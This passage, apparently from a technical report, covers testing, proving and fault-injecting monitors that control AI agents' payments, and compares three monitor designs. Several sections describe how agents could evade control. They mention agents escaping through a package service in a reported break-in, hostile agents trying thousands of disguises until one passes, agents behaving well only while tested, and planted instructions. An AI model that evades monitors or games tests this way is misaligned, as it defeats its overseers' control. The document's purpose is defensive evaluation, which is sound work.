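| Decisions come within a fixed time | Send the longest permitted requests at full load | A decision is late, or the monitor skips the check |
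| The monitor accepts only authenticated rule updates | Send an unsigned update, an altered one and a genuine but outdated one | The monitor installs any of them |
| The chip can attest which version is running | Load an older version and ask for a report | The report names the newer version |
| Loss of the monitor has a defined result | Cut its power, crash its software and disconnect its cable, one at a time | The result differs from the documented one |

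The outdated update is a useful test because its signature is valid. If the firm removed a fraudulent supplier last month, an attacker who can reinstall the previous rules can restore that supplier.

Tests for overlooked routes are the least conclusive, because testers try only the routes they think of. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents got out through a package service that the network was supposed to have. The firm should also list every device and service the machine can reach, and explain why each one can't carry a payment.

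A monitor that blocked everything would pass several of these tests, so the firm also has to run ordinary work through it and count the false blocks.

### Proof of a small monitor

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. The model example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a precise specification describes. No input can make that code overflow a buffer or follow an invalid pointer. Later proofs showed that a program can't change memory it has no permission to write. A monitor needs this guarantee to protect its rules.

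The original proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a kernel of 12 million lines, the size of Linux when Jain and colleagues compared it with Xen, would take more than 27,000 person-years. This is a strong practical reason for Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small.

The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as documented, that the start-up code is correct and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. A monitor built on seL4 would therefore need a correctly configured IOMMU. The proof also can't detect a mistake in the specification, such as a payment limit with an extra zero.

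### Verification of a circuit

Engineers can check a circuit before manufacture by simulating its design or by proving facts about it. If a circuit compares a 32-bit amount with a 32-bit limit, there are about 18 quintillion possible pairs, and a simulator that tried a billion a second would need 585 years to test them all. A formal verification tool can prove the comparison correct for every pair, usually in seconds, because it analyzes the circuit's logic instead of trying the inputs one by one.

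Neither method covers the manufactured chip, where a voltage disturbance can make correct logic give a wrong answer. Forzani's tests of the GPU kill switch, for example, provide evidence about the circuit's logic but don't show how a real chip would behave under attack.

Some on-chip checks have no exact rule to prove, so designers have to measure their accuracy in trials. *ShadowScope* (2025), for example, proposes adding circuits to a GPU to help compare a program's behaviour with a reference built from trusted runs. How close the match has to be is a statistical question.

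### Model checking

A model checker works on a simplified description of a design. The description lists the facts that can change, such as which rules are in force and whether the network is up, and the steps that change them. The checker follows every possible step from the starting state and looks for a state that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there. *TraceFix* (2026) uses a checker called TLC to find faults in how agents coordinate. TLC explores every order of events within the limits that the user sets.

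The limits are necessary because the number of states grows very quickly. In an example from *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022), going from four connected computers to six raised the number of states from 4,097 to 262,145. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifying agents' claims, reports complete checks of three small models with 38,563 states in total. A check of a larger model covered more than 166 million states without finding a violation, but the computer ran out of capacity before it had explored every state.

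A design can also pass because the rule is too weak to catch anything. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) guards against this by checking deliberately broken versions of its agent model. The model has 273 states and five rules, including one that no tool call may run without a permission token. The checker found the fault in all five broken versions. Replaying each violation against the running software, as *AgentRFC* (2026) does, can also show whether the fault exists outside the model.

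*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that standard model checking assumes the system's behaviour is fully known and predictable. A language model doesn't fit that description, but a monitor with fixed rules can, so the designer can model the monitor exactly and treat the agent as able to request anything at any time.

### What 1,738 states prove

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) used TLC to check a design for controlling agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. Before the model picks each token, a monitor running in a trusted execution environment sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. In Sharma's example, a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a cancer drug from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and the model can no longer write the old dose.

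TLC generated 1,738 states, but only 324 were distinct because different sequences of events often lead to the same state. The monitor did not permit a forbidden action in any of them. Within the model, this is stronger evidence than 1,738 successful tests, because it rules out a violation under every possible order of rule updates, network failures and requests.

But the model is very small, with one agent, at most five policy versions, and three actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a referral to a person. Since the model labels the unsafe dose as unsafe, the check can't test whether the real rules would identify one. Sharma acknowledges that the rules have to be right, and that a permitted dose can still harm a patient who takes another drug. The model also leaves out agents acting at the same time and realistic conflicts between rule updates.

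One weakness the check didn't cover is that the monitor confirms its rules through attestation only every 60 seconds, so an urgent change may have to wait. Sharma calculates that up to 8,194 actions could go ahead under the old rules in that time, and proposes an emergency signal to shorten the wait. The model apparently compares each action with the rules the monitor currently holds, so it wouldn't count these actions as violations.

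The paper is also inconsistent about where the monitor blocks tokens. It treats the GPU as untrusted and puts this step in protected CPU memory, but its performance discussion has the step running on the GPU, where an attacker who controlled the GPU could skip it. TLC couldn't have found this problem because the model it checked doesn't include a GPU.

The check also doesn't establish how fast the monitor is. Sharma's figure of under one millisecond per decision is a target, not a measurement.

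### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers break parts of the system on purpose and record how it responds. They might cut the power, flip bits in memory, fill the log or disconnect the approval database. The results apply only to the faults tested, but this is the most direct way to find out what happens when the monitor fails.

The effect of a fault depends on when it happens. If the monitor loses power before it approves a payment, the payment should not go out. If the monitor loses power after sending the payment but just before recording it, it may send the payment again when it restarts. Testers should therefore cut the power at each step of a payment and count the payments that reach the dummy bank.

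Ordinary maintenance can also cause a fault. A kernel update could leave Argus, the part of Sentry that reads the host's memory, without a matching map of that memory. A tester could install a kernel for which Argus has no map, then try to make a payment from a script. If the firm's rule accepts payments only from the approved payment tool, the monitor should refuse the payment because it can't identify the program that sent it.

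### A conformance profile for the moment of execution

A conformance profile is a set of requirements that different products can implement and test in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose one called EBL-Core for the point at which an approved action gains the authority to take effect. Their example is a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a payee called Alice. It has to go through these steps:

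1. The agent submits one complete action, with the payee, amount, network and maximum fee already fixed.
2. Two sets of rules both have to permit it. The root rules allow at most 10,000. The operational rules lower the limit to 9,000, but they could not raise it or remove any other root requirement.
3. Every required piece of evidence has to be valid, such as Alice's place on the approved list. If any evidence is missing, expired, unknown or contradictory, the monitor blocks the transfer.
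4. The monitor records its decision with fingerprints of the action, the rules and the evidence. This record doesn't authorise the transfer by itself.
5. The monitor issues a separate grant that works once, for this action only.
6. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again, marks the grant as used and makes the transfer, all as one indivisible step.

If someone changes the payee from Alice to Bob after the decision, the fingerprint no longer matches and the grant doesn't work.

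The profile has four levels. Level 0 requires only that a design give a clear decision with a reason, and block the action if the evaluation fails. Level 2, the minimum for claiming full conformance, requires all six steps. Level 3 adds an independently specified verifier, published tests and comparisons between implementations.

In a paper from a security company, Wu and colleagues tested a small Python program for financial transfers. It gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases and in 15 further checks, including checks for altered records and expired grants. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a request to use a grant competed with a request to cancel it, and no transfer went through after a cancellation.

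The tests show that the requirements are precise enough to program. They also revealed that the program that makes decisions and a separate verifier classified an empty payee field differently. But both programs use the same code to put each action into a standard form before computing its fingerprint. If that code left out the fee, for example, both would accept a changed fee.

The sixth step is much easier in this program than in practice. The "transfer" was a change in the program's own memory, protected by a lock, whereas a real bank runs on other computers and can't share that lock. Wu and colleagues also say that the profile doesn't establish complete mediation. It defines how one gate should work, and the firm still has to make sure that no payment can bypass the gate. For example, the bank could reject any payment without a signed grant.

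### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Trials with live agents test the rules, the monitor and the rest of the machine together. Testers plant harmful instructions in the agents' tasks and count how many forbidden payments reach a dummy bank.

Suppose that the monitor misses a share p of forbidden payments. The chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

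(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the firm can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below one in a thousand. Lower rates quickly become expensive to demonstrate:

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | Agent time at ten minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
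| 300 | 1% | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 57 years |

Running many agents in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computing needed. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 4,700 trials to support the same one-in-a-thousand claim.

The trials also have to be independent. ContractWarden had no misses in 570 runs, but those runs repeated only 19 tests. Zero misses in 19 independent trials suggests a miss rate below about 15%, compared with about 0.5% for 570 independent trials. Even the 15% limit assumes that the tests are a random sample of possible attacks.

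### Agents that adapt

The 3/n limit applies to attacks like those in the trials, but a hostile agent can choose different ones. Suppose one in a thousand ways of disguising a payment gets past the monitor. By the same formula, an agent that tries 3,000 disguises has a 95% chance of finding one that works. It can then use that disguise every time, which raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 100%. Trying 3,000 disguises is realistic, since OpenAI's agents made thousands of failed attempts during the Hugging Face break-in. An agent might also recognise the trials as a test and behave well until they are over.

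More trials of the same kind won't solve this, because the testers also have to adapt. The firm should show them the rules, let them learn from each failed attempt and record how long they take to get a payment through. A fixed set of older attacks might not have included the planted line of text that defeated Kekatos and colleagues' check on payees. The result still depends on the testers' skill, so the firm should repeat the exercise when a more capable model comes out.

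Limiting retries also helps. If the monitor stops the agent after three blocked attempts, the chance of finding a working disguise falls from 95% to about 0.3%. The firm has to apply the limit to all its agents together, or a thousand agents could make three attempts each. For requirements that the firm can state exactly, such as "the host cannot write the rules", a proof is better than any number of trials because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

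### Three designs against the checklist

The table applies the checklist to the PUMP, which checks tags inside the processor core; Sentry, which checks traffic on a DPU; and Forzani's switch, which stops a GPU. "Shown" means the designers published test or simulation results. "Stated" means the only evidence is the maker's or designer's description. "Unknown" means the published accounts discussed so far don't settle the point.

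| Requirement | PUMP | Sentry | Forzani's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route out passes the monitor | Unknown for devices and the operating system | Stated for the path to the model; some other routes bypass it | Not met: running scripts continue |
| The host cannot write its rules or state | Stated for ordinary programs; unknown for a hostile kernel | Stated | Stated |
| The hardware can hold outputs | Shown for writes to memory | Stated | Not met: it stops the model, not a request |
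| It can read the facts in the rules | Shown for tags; it can't compare amounts | Stated for traffic it can decrypt | Unknown: depends on the outside monitor |
| Decisions come within a fixed time | Average slowdown shown; longest wait unknown | Unknown for a single request | Shown once the message arrives; unknown for the decision to send it |
| Rule updates are authenticated | Unknown | Unknown | Shown for stop messages; unknown for new keys |
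| The running version can be attested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loss of the monitor has a defined result | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the GPU probably keeps running |

All the "shown" entries come from simulations, and Sentry has no such entries. But Sentry is the only one of the three that a firm can buy, so a customer could run the missing tests. The customer could crash the proxy while an agent sends payments to see whether Sentry fails open or closed. A tester with full control of the host could also try to change the settings of the other network cards that the DPU manages.

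Sentry's maker needs to explain attestation more clearly. An AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's article on Sentry mentions "attested telemetry", which suggests signed records of what agents did. A bank relying on Sentry would also need a signed report of which version and rules were running when a payment was approved.
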